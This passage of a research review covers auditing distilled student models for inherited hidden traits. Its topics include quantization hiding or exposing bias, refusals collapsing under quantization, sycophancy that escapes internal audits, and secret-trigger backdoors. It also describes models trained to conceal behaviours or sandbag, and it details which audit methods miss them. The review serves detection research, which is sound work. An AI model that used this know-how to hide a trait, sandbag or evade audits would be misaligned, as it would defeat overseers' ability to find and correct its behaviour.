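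The choice of quantizer hardly affected these students. Their net strength was 0.99 and 1.02 times its 16-bit value under 4-bit HQQ, and 1.04 and 0.98 times under NF4. Across all the quantized versions, including HQQ with the output layer, it ranged from 0.98 to 1.19, while the range for the students trained on numbers was about five times as wide, from 0.27 to 1.40. When the researchers reversed or shuffled the errors, the ranges were 0.64 to 1.19 and 0.22 to 1.58, so the second was only about 2.5 times as wide.

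Masud and Shefa's experiment cannot establish their claim that the extreme volatility is unique to subliminally acquired traits. The students trained on numbers went through 342 training steps, compared with 9 for explicit training, and their weights changed more. Either the way they learned the preference or the size of the weight change could have made the preference fragile. An experiment could separate these explanations by training an explicit student on text that rarely mentions pandas, so that it also needs hundreds of steps to reach 51%.

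Uncertainty does not explain the difference, since both groups started near 50%, but quantization does generally change uncertain answers more often. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared ten models with 50 quantized versions on 13 sets of questions. Quantization changed 10% to 20% of the answers a model was unsure about, but usually less than 2% of its confident answers. In some tests, up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased even though the overall bias score did not change significantly. The 4-bit versions changed four to six times as many answers as the 8-bit ones.

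### Refusals that collapse while their direction survives

Quantization can also weaken the link between internal measurements and behaviour in models that did not inherit a bias. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of six models and several formats. In nine combinations, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points, while an automatic measure of text quality fell by less than two points or rose.

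Kadadekar then looked for a warning sign inside the models. The refusal direction, which separates harmful requests from harmless ones in the activations, had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with its 16-bit version in every quantized model checked. The similarity was no lower in models that had stopped refusing than in the others. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that ablating the refusal direction in compressed models made harmful requests succeed much more often, even in models whose safety had already got worse. These models therefore still relied on it.

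A cosine does not measure how far a harmful request moves the activations along the refusal direction, and Kadadekar leaves that measurement to future work. A model could keep its refusal direction but refuse less because harmful requests no longer move its activations far enough along it. The same could be true of the panda students under NF4.

### Precision during training

Lower precision can also affect whether a student acquires a trait. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, trained students on their teacher's full probabilities, leaving the preferred word out of the loss. A small Pythia model's probability of giving that word rose to 0.49 when it trained with 32-bit weights, but only to 0.035 when it trained with 16-bit weights throughout. For a small Qwen model, the probability was 0.79 with 32-bit weights and 0.16 with 16-bit weights.

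Madl traces the difference to small updates that accumulate over many steps. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, for example, neighbouring numbers near 0.05 are about 0.00024 apart. Adding 0.0001 to a weight near 0.05 therefore leaves it unchanged, however often the optimiser repeats the update, while at 32 bits a thousand such updates add up to 0.1.

Madl also tested the Pythia students at both 32 and 16 bits. The student trained at 32 bits gave the word a probability of 0.49 in both tests, and the student trained at 16 bits gave it 0.035 in both. Madl concludes that an auditor can test a model "at any precision" without hiding a trait the model has.

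| | Madl | Masud and Shefa |
|---|---|---|
| When the precision changed | during training or testing | after training |
| Precisions compared | 32 and 16 bits | 16, 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits |
| What the student learned from | the teacher's full probabilities | numbers sampled from the teacher |
| Weights trained | all | a LoRA addition |
| Result | 16-bit training mostly prevents the trait; 16-bit testing does not hide it | little change at 8 bits; large changes at 4 bits that depend on the quantizer |

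The results are compatible, but Madl's conclusion is too broad. Madl never tested below 16 bits, and Masud and Shefa found that 4-bit NF4 quantization hides most of a trait that is present in the model.

16-bit training is not a dependable defence either. Training software commonly computes in 16 bits while keeping a 32-bit master copy of the weights, and Madl's students acquired the full trait under this setup. Masud and Shefa's students acquired the preference for pandas even though they were fine-tuned in bfloat16. This is likely because LoRA trains separate matrices, one of which starts at zero, where 16-bit numbers are so closely spaced that small updates are not rounded away. Madl also found that one conditional behaviour, agreeing with users' false claims, passed to students almost unchanged under 16-bit training.

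### Auditing the version that users get

Quantization changed the strength of the panda preference, but the preference was never hidden. A few questions at 16 bits would have been enough to detect it, and even under NF4 the panda students named the animal 10 to 11 points more often than the controls. By contrast, the letter choices of Phi-3-medium's student showed no bias.

In other settings, quantization can expose behaviour not seen at higher precision. Masud and Shefa cite an attack in which Egashira and colleagues (2024) built models that behaved well at full precision and harmfully once quantized. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) describes findings that some weaknesses appear only at 4 bits, and that models can recover up to 83% of the sensitive information they were trained to forget. Nobody has reported quantizing Phi-3-medium's student in several ways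 to see whether its letter choices shift.

An audit of one version of a model may understate or overstate the bias in another. An auditor who tested only the NF4 version of the panda students would measure a bias of about 10 points, while a user who ran the same students with HQQ would see a bias of 44 to 50 points. Ferrara (2026), in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, argues that an evaluation is valid only for the version tested, and that evaluators should have to name that version's configuration.

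A label such as "4-bit" is not precise enough for an audit. Ferrara measured one version of Qwen3.6-27B with that label and found that it averaged 5.2 bits per weight, because it keeps some parts at higher precision. Different software can also run identical weights at different precisions. The auditor should record the exact file, the quantizer and the software. When a developer publishes a student's weights, anyone can quantize them, so the developer can test the common versions but cannot guarantee how the others will behave.

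An audit of the right version can still miss bias if its questions are unsuitable. In Ferrara's tests of Qwen3.6-27B, refusals and multiple-choice bias scores hardly changed at any level of compression. However, an independent judge model found stereotypes in 24% of the open-ended answers at 4 bits and 27% at about 1 bit. The small rise is weak evidence that compression causes the stereotypes, but short questions would have missed them at either level.

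Retesting a quantized student need not be expensive, because the auditor can put the same questions to the 16-bit and quantized versions. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, give a conservative bound on the smallest change such a test can detect,

δ ≤ (1.96 + 0.84) √(ρ/m)

where m is the number of questions, ρ is the share on which the two versions disagree, and the constants again stand for a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. If the versions disagree on 10% of questions, an auditor needs about 2,000 questions to detect a change of two percentage points.

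## Inherited conditional behaviour that internal audits miss

Madl reports that some students inherited a habit of agreeing with users' false claims, which suitable questions reveal but internal audits could not identify. The same audits worked well on other inherited traits, and Madl attributes the difference to where in the network each trait takes effect. Phi-3-medium's student was the opposite case, with a bias that researchers could find inside the model but not in its answers.

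### Predicting transfer before training

Madl calls a component the carrier if removing or replacing it stops a trait from transferring but leaves the rest of the student's learning intact. A screen is any number that an auditor computes, before training the student, to predict whether a trait will transfer. With a screen, a developer could reject a risky teacher without paying for the training run.

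Madl's main screen is called coverage. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights when it acquired the trait, and let d₀ be the student's first update when it starts to imitate the teacher from the same initial weights. Then

coverage = cos(d₀, Δ) = (d₀·Δ) / (‖d₀‖ ‖Δ‖)

Coverage measures how much of the student's first step points in the direction the teacher moved. The theorem of Cloud and colleagues implies only that coverage cannot be negative, to first order.

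Madl tested coverage on a small network that classifies images of handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and some auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher trained only on the digits. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and trained only to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs on images of random noise, yet it learned to recognise digits. Across 54 kinds of noise, coverage and the student's digit accuracy had a rank correlation of about 0.95, where 1 means that both rank the kinds in the same order. The length of the first update, ignoring its direction, had a rank correlation of −0.36 with accuracy.

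Madl then computed coverage for five new kinds of noise and used it to predict each student's accuracy before training it. The predictions were off by 5.9 percentage points on average. Madl had expected one of the five, high-frequency noise, to transfer poorly, but the accuracy predicted from coverage was 81.5%, and the student reached 82.5%.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tracked the same kind of students throughout training. The students' updates leaned towards the trait on about 78% of steps, with an average cosine of only 0.0075. They still classified 55% of digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

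### A word left out of the training loss

In language models, the coverage of the distillation data doesn't reliably predict which biases a student inherits. Madl fine-tuned teachers to favour a single word, such as "seven" or "owl", then trained students on the teachers' full probabilities over random text, with the favoured word excluded from the loss. The students' average probability of giving that word on neutral prompts still rose from about 0.00007 to 0.51 in Pythia-410M and to 0.62 in Qwen3.5-0.8B.

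The output layer explains why a student can inherit a preference for "seven" by matching the probabilities of other tokens. Each token's logit is the dot product of the final activations h and the token's own row in the output matrix W. As Bau Lab points out, a model has far more tokens than h has entries, so the rows must share directions. A teacher that favours "seven" also gives more probability to "eight", "nine" and "six". To match those probabilities, the student shifts h by some Δh. This raises the logit of "seven" by W_seven·Δh, because the row for "seven" points in roughly the same direction as the rows for the other number words.

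Madl checked this account by also excluding the most closely related tokens from the loss. The probability of the favoured word fell from 0.49 to 0.33 with 5 of them excluded, 0.21 with 20 and 0.03 with 100. Excluding equally common but unrelated tokens changed nothing. The account also fits the sharp drop in transfer that Tang and colleagues saw when they left animal names out of the loss.

The same thing happens with words that a developer might want to filter out. Madl used ten brand names as harmless stand-ins for sensitive targets, and the excluded name's probability rose to 0.40 on average. Madl also excluded a public list of 403 offensive terms from the loss and tested five of them. All five became at least a thousand times more likely than in the base model.

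Low coverage does not rule out inheritance in these students. Madl trained one student from a sibling of the teacher's base model, produced in a separate training run. Its coverage was 0.07, compared with 0.29 for a student built from the teacher's own base model, but the word transferred at least as strongly. Separately trained models learn similar relations between their output rows, so this route does not need shared initial weights. By contrast, training on numbers sampled from a teacher transfers little between different base models.

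Coverage can look useful in one family of models and fail in another. Madl measured this with the AUROC, the chance that a trait that transfers scores higher than one that does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across 50 words per model, the AUROC was 0.94 in a Pythia model and 0.49 in a Qwen model. Even with a threshold loose enough to raise false alarms on 20% of harmless cases, the screen missed 70% of the transfers in the Qwen model.

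### Scanning the finished student

An auditor can easily find a favoured word in a trained student without access to the teacher or knowing which word to look for. Madl's scan measures the student's next-token probabilities on neutral prompts and finds the token whose probability is most abnormally high compared with control students. Its AUROC for telling biased students from controls was 0.999 in Pythia and 0.996 in Qwen. Leaving the word out of the loss hides the trait only from someone reading the training targets, because the trait is the word's raised probability, which the scan can measure in the finished student.

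Setting the threshold is the difficult part. If an auditor tested each of 50,000 tokens separately and accepted a 5% chance of a false flag on each, a clean student would produce about 2,500 false flags. Madl instead trained 30 control students, took each one's highest anomaly score across all tokens, and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of those maxima. The audit flags a student only if its highest score exceeds this threshold, which accounts for the number of tokens searched.

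This procedure aims for a false-positive rate of 5%, but it falsely flagged 2 of 30 controls, or 6.7%. Each control counts for 3.3 percentage points, so the measured rate could not have been closer to 5%. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1% to 22%. An auditor who needs a reliable rate of 1% would have to train hundreds of controls, each from a teacher known to lack the trait.

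In this calibrated test, the AUROC was again 0.999 over 60 biased students, including some that produced the favoured word with a probability of only 0.0002. The favoured word was among the five most suspicious tokens in 80% of cases. All the misses involved the same favoured word, which ranked between sixth and sixteenth.

Once the auditor finds the word, they can remove the preference. Madl subtracted from the word's output row everything it shared with the rows of the words closest to it. In Pythia-410M, this cut the word's probability from about 0.5 to below 0.001 and left the model's predictions on ordinary text unchanged. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect. The edit works only if the auditor knows which row to change. When Madl instead made all the output rows less alike, the model lost its ability to use language before the preference faded.

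The scan suits these students because their teachers had learned to favour one chosen word. Other teachers may hold a trait differently. Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, gave teachers a favourite animal or an emotion and then banned the tokens that revealed it. In teachers that got the trait by fine-tuning, it mainly made the first fragment of the animal's name more likely, and banning that fragment stopped it. In teachers that got it from a system prompt, it acted more like a concept, and bans moved it to other tokens. A teacher that favoured snails wrote "snail" when digits were banned, and "snai" when "snail" was banned too. Madl did not scan students of prompted teachers, whose bias may be spread over more tokens.

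### Agreeing with false claims

Sycophancy is harder to find because it depends on what the user says. Madl fine-tuned a teacher, starting from Google's Gemma-3-1B, to agree with factual claims whether or not they were true and to answer neutrally when the user made no claim. A model that simply says "yes" more often would look similar, so Madl measured

extra agreement = (rise in agreement with false claims) − (rise in agreement with true claims)

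where both rises are relative to the base model. A general lean towards "yes" raises both terms equally and cancels out.

The student then trained on the teacher's probabilities for replies to other claims, with words such as "yes", "no", "right" and "wrong" excluded from the loss. Over three runs, its agreement with false claims rose 63% as much as the teacher's had, while its probability of giving a word of agreement on prompts with no claim stayed at 0.06. When Madl left those words in the loss, the first figure rose to 77%, but the probability of agreement on prompts with no claim rose to 0.96.

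Madl then repeated the tests that had worked for the favoured word. In the table, the figures for the word are the student's probability of giving it, and the figures for sycophancy are shares of the teacher's effect.

| What Madl changed | Favoured word | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | about 0.5 | 0.63 |
| excluded related tokens from the loss as well | 0.03 | 0.59 |
| trained everything except the output layer | 0.54 | 0.66 |
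| trained only the output layer | about 0 | 0.08 |
| edited the flagged tokens' output rows afterwards | below 0.001 | no change |

Both traits come from changes in the layers before the output layer. The word preference also depends on the overlap between output rows, which turns a push towards "eight" and "nine" into a push towards "seven". Sycophancy doesn't depend on this overlap, so excluding related tokens barely weakens it. It survived even when Madl excluded as many as a thousand of the tokens that best predicted agreement.

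### Why the scan cannot identify it

The scan flagged the sycophantic student as abnormal, but the auditor could not tell from the flagged tokens what was wrong. No token means "agree with the user even when the user is mistaken". The student may say "yes" in one reply and repeat the user's error in another, and "yes" is also the right reply to a true claim. Editing the output rows of the most suspicious tokens therefore left the sycophancy as strong as before.

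Madl concludes that sycophancy escapes all four stages of an audit: a screen before training, a scan and repair afterwards, an active test that compares students trained at different precisions, and a general edit meant to block any trait without identifying it. This overstates the result for the scan, which would show an auditor that the student differs from the controls, and the auditor could then decline to release it. The other stages were less informative. In the screen, coverage stayed between 0.04 and 0.09 when Madl varied the students' training text, and it did not predict which students would inherit more. The active test relied on low precision weakening an inherited trait, as it does for the favoured word, but sycophancy barely changed. The general edit acts on the output layer, which the behaviour hardly depends on.

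Madl has also not located the part of the network that carries the behaviour. After training, the change in a student's weights had a cosine similarity of about 0.11 with the change in the teacher's weights. When Madl removed the component along the teacher's change, 80% to 88% of the transferred sycophancy remained.

### A test aimed at false claims

An auditor who suspects sycophancy can detect it by testing for it directly. Madl gave the students true and false claims and collected their free-text replies. A separate model, Mistral-Small-24B, then judged whether each reply agreed with the user, without being told which claims were true. Students trained without changing the output layer showed 0.57 of the teacher's extra agreement in Qwen2.5-3B and 0.82 in Gemma-3-4B. Control students, whose teacher gave neutral replies, scored −0.01 and −0.06.

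The judge failed on the opposite habit, disagreeing with users whatever they say. A control student that only declined to confirm true claims scored 0.86 to 1.03 times the contrarian teacher's effect, so the test could not distinguish disagreeing with users from declining to confirm their claims.

Sycophancy can also pass to a model through ordinary development. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers trained it to prefer some models' replies to others'. The researchers asked it 1,000 factual questions that it answered correctly, then objected to each answer with remarks such as "Are you sure?". The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before the preference training and 32% afterwards. The training data contained no clear examples of a model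 giving in like this. An audit that asked each question once would have found no difference, because the model's first answers were right both before and after the training.

Sycophancy is hard to find mainly for an auditor who does not know what to look for. If a student's rate of agreement with false claims rose from 10% to 60%, an auditor would need only about ten questions per model to detect the increase, according to the sample-size formula for comparing two rates.

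### Conditions that nobody would guess

A careful auditor would probably test for sycophancy, a familiar fault, but would be less likely to test for a secret trigger. Madl taught a teacher to refuse requests marked "restricted" unless the prompt also contained an arbitrary trigger, then trained students with the words for accepting and refusing excluded from the loss. Madl scored how much more the trigger raised compliance with restricted requests than with allowed ones. The teacher scored 2.0, and the students' averages were between 1.90 and 1.99. The requests were harmless, so the experiment tested only whether the students inherited the rule.

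The scan flagged these students because words of compliance had become slightly more likely, but it did not reveal the trigger. Madl then searched for an artificial prompt that would make a student comply without the trigger, expecting a student with a hidden rule to comply more easily. In Gemma-3-1B, the student with the rule complied at a rate of 0.31, compared with an average of 0.78 for clean students, so the test would have ranked it as the safest. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, the result for the student with the rule fell within the range of the clean students. Madl did not search for the trigger itself, probe the activations or fine-tune the student further.

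*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) prove that, for certain kinds of network, a malicious trainer can plant behaviour that no efficient test will detect, even one with full access to the weights.

### How general the result is

Madl is the sole author of these experiments, and most of the models are small. The sycophantic students had between one and four billion weights, and Madl measured their agreement on only about 20 facts. The main results held in two model families, for both agreeing and disagreeing with users. These results show that particular checks failed, but a better one might succeed.

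The most important limit of both experiments is that their training prompts included the condition that triggers the behaviour. The sycophantic students trained on replies to factual claims, and the students with a secret rule trained on prompts that contained the trigger. Neither experiment shows that a conditional behaviour can pass through unrelated data, as a love of owls can.

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Beyond Owls* that a student model can inherit a conditional behaviour from its teacher. They fine-tuned a teacher to answer in French when the prompt contained a female name, then trained students on 90,000 lists of numbers that contained no names or French. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a female name, and on none with a male name or no name. They also did so on 20.2% of prompts with female names that the teacher had not been trained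 on. An audit with no female names in its prompts would have missed this behaviour.

These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens. Training on sampled numbers alone took 4.5 million lists, and the rate peaked at 17.0%. Conditional behaviour may not transfer. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that a teacher with a triggered policy did not pass it on, though the teacher had learned the policy only weakly.

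*Beyond Owls* also gives a reason to doubt internal audits that look for a single direction. A student trained on a teacher's answers to unrelated requests counted letters with 59.8% accuracy, compared with 27.3% for the base model. Dubiński and colleagues then trained a steering vector directly on the counting task and added it to the base model, but this reproduced only part of what the student had inherited. The steered model reached 48.8% accuracy, and it was never right on counts higher than any in the teacher's training, where the student was right 11.1% of the time.

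## Auditing the student against the model it was trained from

An auditor may have the weights of a student's base model but no control students, because each control needs a teacher known to lack the bias. The auditor can then use model diffing, which compares a fine-tuned model with the model its training started from to find out what the training changed. This method suits an auditor who has no particular bias in mind. However, all fine-tuning changes a model, so the auditor still has to work out which changes are biases and which of those came from the teacher.

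### Reading the average change in activations

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), which needs the weights of both the original and the finetuned model but not the training data.

1. The auditor runs both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and records their activations at the middle layer for the first five tokens.
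2. The auditor subtracts the base model's activations from the student's and averages over the samples, which gives one vector for each of the five positions.
3. Two tools turn each vector into a list of words. The logit lens treats the vector as if it were the model's final activations and computes logits from it. Patchscope inserts the vector into a prompt that leads the model to repeat a word, and records which word the model produces.
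4. The auditor adds each vector to the student's activations while the student answers 20 unrelated requests, as strongly as possible without making the answers incoherent.
5. A language-model agent receives the word lists and the steered answers. It guesses what the student was trained to do, and can put a few questions to both models.

Minder and colleagues tested this on 33 models with known unusual training, such as on false facts or risky financial advice. Agents guessed what each model had been trained on, and another model graded the guesses from 1 to 5, where 2 generally meant that the agent had the broad subject right. An agent built on GPT-5 that had the ADL results and could ask five questions scored at least 2 on 91% of the models and at least 4 on 30%. With the ADL results and no questions, it scored at least 2 on 82% and at least 4 on 24%. An agent that could only chat with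 the models scored at least 2 on 39% and at least 4 on 1%, even with 50 questions.

One of the 33 models was a subliminal student, a Qwen2.5-7B model trained on numbers from a cat-loving teacher. When the researchers steered it with its own activation difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about "cozy cat coffee". The agent identified the love of cats without asking the student anything. However, Minder and colleagues chose this student because it was the only openly available one that reliably showed its preference, so the test does not cover unexpressed biases. The result may not be typical of expressed biases either, because when Hadley and Gultepe decoded the shifts in students of prompted teachers, they got mostly unrelated word fragments.

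The traces also weaken when the training data is varied. Minder and colleagues suspected that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example shares some content, a model can lower its loss by always leaning towards that content. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's component along the ADL vector with the base model's. The model then predicted its training data worse, and in two of three model families it predicted ordinary text better. They next mixed web text into 40,000 training documents. Adding one web text for every ten documents weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts no agent averaged above 2. Models broadly trained as chat assistants showed little or no trace.

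Dilution does not always remove the traces, as *How to train your model organism* (2026) found when mixing chat data into documents about baking cakes. But a developer who distils a general-purpose assistant uses varied data, so ADL would probably fall short of its 91% on such a student.

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the two models' logits instead of their activations. It lists the tokens whose logits the fine-tuning raised most at each position in a collection of ordinary text, then counts which tokens are listed most often. This resembles Madl's scan for elevated tokens, with the base model in place of control students. *Diff Mining* found more relevant tokens than ADL at every level of dilution, up to two parts of ordinary text to one of training data. On models with planted biases, a single pass found tokens related to about a third of the biases. Much of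 what ADL reads in the activations therefore also seems to be present in the output probabilities, which an auditor can measure without the student's weights.

### Training a model to describe its own changes

Another approach is to have the student describe what it has learned. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim et al., 2025) presents one version, called Diff Interpretation Tuning. The auditor fine-tunes many copies of the base model, each with a known change, and then trains a single LoRA adapter that makes any of these copies describe its own change. Applying the adapter to a new student trained from the same base model should make that student describe its change too.

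Goel and colleagues made 4,760 copies, each trained to bring up a different topic only when the user's message began with a code that had the right three-digit prefix. They trained the addition on 4,660 copies and tested it on the other 100 by asking, "What topic were you trained on?" A judge model scored the answers from 1 to 5. For Qwen3-4B, the average was 4.76 with the addition and 1.21 without it. Asking 20 ordinary questions instead scored 1.38. The addition still scored above 4.5 when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code, a kind of trigger not used in its training.

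The method works only on changes like those it was trained on. On models fine-tuned on news stories, the topic addition scored 1.25, barely better than asking the model directly. Goel and colleagues also trained an addition to report the code prefix, and it failed on all 100 test models. An auditor might therefore learn that a student has a hidden behaviour without learning what triggers it.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, used a wider range of behaviours, from harmless quirks to harmful role-play, across hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B. They added a second training stage that rewards accurate reports over invented ones. Their main test used 56 models from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) that had been given hidden behaviours and trained not to confess them. The adapter drew a correct description at least once from 50 of these models.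 They also tested it on nine models that had learned to comply with harmful requests written in cipher. A summary of the adapter's answers, limited to five guesses, identified the loss of refusals 57.8% of the time, but the adapter never mentioned the cipher.

Shenoy and colleagues describe the false-positive rate as high. When they applied the adapter to the unmodified base model, it often claimed behaviours that belonged to the training copies. They also tested two models that sandbag, meaning they deliberately perform below their ability. These models reported some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of responses, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that do not sandbag. A single such report therefore only about doubles the odds that a model sandbags. If one model in ten sandbagged, it would raise the probability from 10% to about 19%. About 95 independent responses per model would be enough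 to distinguish the two rates, provided the auditor had measured the false-report rate on clean models with the same base.

Reducing false reports can also reduce correct ones. When Shenoy and colleagues included harmless role-play among the training copies, the average rate of correct reports on AuditBench models fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. They suspect that the harmless examples taught the adapter not to predict harmful behaviour. The adapter is also weaker on traits that the base model already had. For two behaviours, the rates of correct reports were 22% and 26% when fine-tuning added the behaviour after the adapter was trained, and 8% and 10% when the base model had it from the start.

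### Distill to Detect

In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) try to strengthen a student's bias before anyone audits it, using a cartridge. A language model stores vectors for each token it reads and uses them to process later tokens. A cartridge is a short sequence of these vectors learned through training instead of computed from text, so it acts like a system prompt that need not correspond to any words.

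The auditor freezes the base model, attaches a cartridge the size of 16 tokens, and trains the cartridge until the base model's output probabilities are as close as possible to the student's on 5,000 ordinary requests. The auditor then tests the base model with the cartridge attached, instead of testing the student directly. This requires access to the base model and to the student's output probabilities, but not to the student's weights.

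The cartridge is too small to copy everything the student learned, so it copies the strongest and most consistent part. Talaei and colleagues show that, for small changes, training the cartridge amounts to finding the best simple approximation to the student's shift in log-probabilities, with each token weighted by its probability under the base model. When they split an owl student's shift into components ordered by strength, the top eight held 86% of the shift towards owl tokens but only 51% of the total shift. As this predicts, detection was best at a middle size. A smaller cartridge could not hold the bias, and a larger one also copied the student's tendency not to mention it.

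Talaei and colleagues trained students on number sequences, using the full probabilities of a teacher whose system prompt favoured owls or the soft drink Fanta. They stopped training when the students named their preference if asked but did not otherwise mention it. They then had Petri, an automated auditor that converses with a model, examine each version in repeated sessions. The table gives the share of sessions in which Petri identified the right preference.

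| Student | Student itself | Cartridge copy | LoRA copy | Fully fine-tuned copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, owl | 37% | 70% | 10% | 17% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Fanta | 33% | 100% | 47% | 47% |
| Qwen3 4B, owl | 12% | 40% | 7% | 23% |
| Qwen3 4B, Fanta | 8% | 47% | 7% | 3% |

The method also worked after the owl student was trained further on mathematics problems. Petri named the preference in 28 of 30 sessions with the cartridge. Part of the advantage over LoRA may come from the teacher having got its preference from a system prompt, which takes the same form inside the model as a cartridge does. A bias from a fine-tuned teacher may be harder to concentrate in a cartridge. Talaei and colleagues add that a cartridge may not pick up a very weak bias.

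These students' preferences were hidden only from an auditor who did not know which subject to ask about. Direct questions elicited the preferences between 50% and 94% of the time, so one question about animals or soft drinks would probably have exposed them. The experiment shows that a cartridge can help an auditor find the right question, but not whether it can reveal a bias that direct questions miss.

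Talaei and colleagues did not audit a control student with no trained preference, and their results suggest that false alarms would be common. Petri's instructions stated that the model had a hidden preference. In about 25% of sessions with the owl and Fanta students, Petri reported that the model favoured nuclear power, a preference nobody had trained into it. At that rate, an auditor who raised the alarm whenever any one of 30 independent sessions reported a bias would almost always raise a false one. Talaei and colleagues therefore count how many sessions agree on the same preference. But this false preference passes that test more easily than the Qwen students' real preferences did before amplification. To dismiss it, an auditor would have to find it equally often in a control student.

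### Internal and behavioural tools on AuditBench

To compare auditing tools, Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. For each behaviour, they trained some versions on conversations in which another model showed it, mixed with an equal number of ordinary conversations, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing it. They then trained each version in one of two ways not to admit the behaviour when asked, which made 56 models.

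An investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools were behavioural. They used an auxiliary model to write many varied prompts and gave the agent all the replies. One had the target model continue plain text without the chat format, which raised success to 58.0%. Another had it write the user's next message (53.2%), and a third supplied the opening words of its answers (51.6%).

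Internal tools helped less, and how much they helped depended on how the target had been trained. They included steering vectors, tools that read activations, and sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features that people can often interpret. With these tools, average success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% on the document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, and from 33.5% to 34.4% on the matching conversation-trained models. On models with the stronger training against confession, the tools made the agent slightly worse. They examined the target without comparing it with its base model.

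Methods that do use the base model have shown a similar pattern. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a method that keeps only the strongest direction in the change to each weight matrix. This method greatly improved results on document-trained models but stayed near the baseline on conversation-trained ones. A method that amplified differences in output probabilities did about as well. Shenoy and colleagues report 59% for an agent with their adapter, against 53% for the next-best tool in their comparison, but 59% is only about one point above the 58.0% in the later version of AuditBench. The conversation-trained models, which were harder to audit, are the closer comparison for distilled students because they learned from another model's replies.

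Part of the difficulty comes from the agents, which ignored the plain text-continuation tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. A steering vector meant to make the target more honest cut the success rate to 22.3%, because the target often confessed to things it did not do and the agents followed the false leads.

AuditBench cannot show whether internal tools find unexpressed biases, because all 56 of its models display their behaviour in the right situation. It also does not measure false alarms, because an agent with one right guess and nine wrong ones succeeds, and every model in the set has a behaviour to find.

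### What a control model reveals

Evidence on false alarms is scarce because few researchers have run these methods on a suitable control. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) believe their paper, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, is the first to do so for model diffing. They planted backdoors (behaviours that a secret trigger switches on) in copies of Qwen3.5-4B. For each backdoored model, they trained a control on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers.

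The best method translates the main directions of the weight change into words. In 11 of 12 settings, a word that named the hidden behaviour was among the first ten. The controls showed that two other apparent successes were false. For one backdoor that removed refusals, refusal words stood out in the comparison with the base model, but they were not a sign of the backdoor. A method for finding triggers ranked the real trigger first or second in some models, but ranked it just as high in their controls, because it had found what the training taught the model to read, whether or not the trigger did anything. An audit of a student trained on numbers could make the same error.

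Crosscoders, which learn one set of features for two models together, have a similar problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that they can present a feature as new when fine-tuning has only changed the direction that represents it, and recommends treating apparently new features as hypotheses. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports a low false-positive rate for an improved version, but its comparison with other methods counts a method as failing only if it finds no feature that affects the behaviour. A method that listed one real feature and several spurious ones would therefore pass.

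| Method | Access needed | Did the tested models show the trait? | Evidence on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens | weights of both models | yes, including the one subliminal student | none from control students |
| Diff Interpretation Tuning | weights, and thousands of labelled copies of the base model | yes, after the trigger | no clean models among the 100 tested |
| Introspection adapters | weights, and hundreds of labelled copies | yes, in the right situation | many invented behaviours on the base model |
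| Distill to Detect | student's output probabilities, and the base model | yes, when asked directly | a false conclusion in about 25% of sessions; no clean student |
| Weight differences (Petrowitsch and colleagues) | weights of both models | yes, after the trigger | two false detections exposed by controls |

None of these tests used a student like Phi-3-medium's, which had an internal bias but no shift in its answers. Diff Mining and Distill to Detect rely on output probabilities, so they can work only if distillation changed the probability of the favoured letter on the texts they use. ADL could in principle detect a change that doesn't affect the output, but it uses activations from the opening tokens of web pages, where a preference among answer letters may have no effect. An auditor could run it on multiple-choice questions instead. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* compares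 a student's LoRA addition with word directions computed from the base model. This comparison does not depend on the text given to the student, though the students it identified mostly showed their traits in some form.

### Turning an internal lead into a behavioural test

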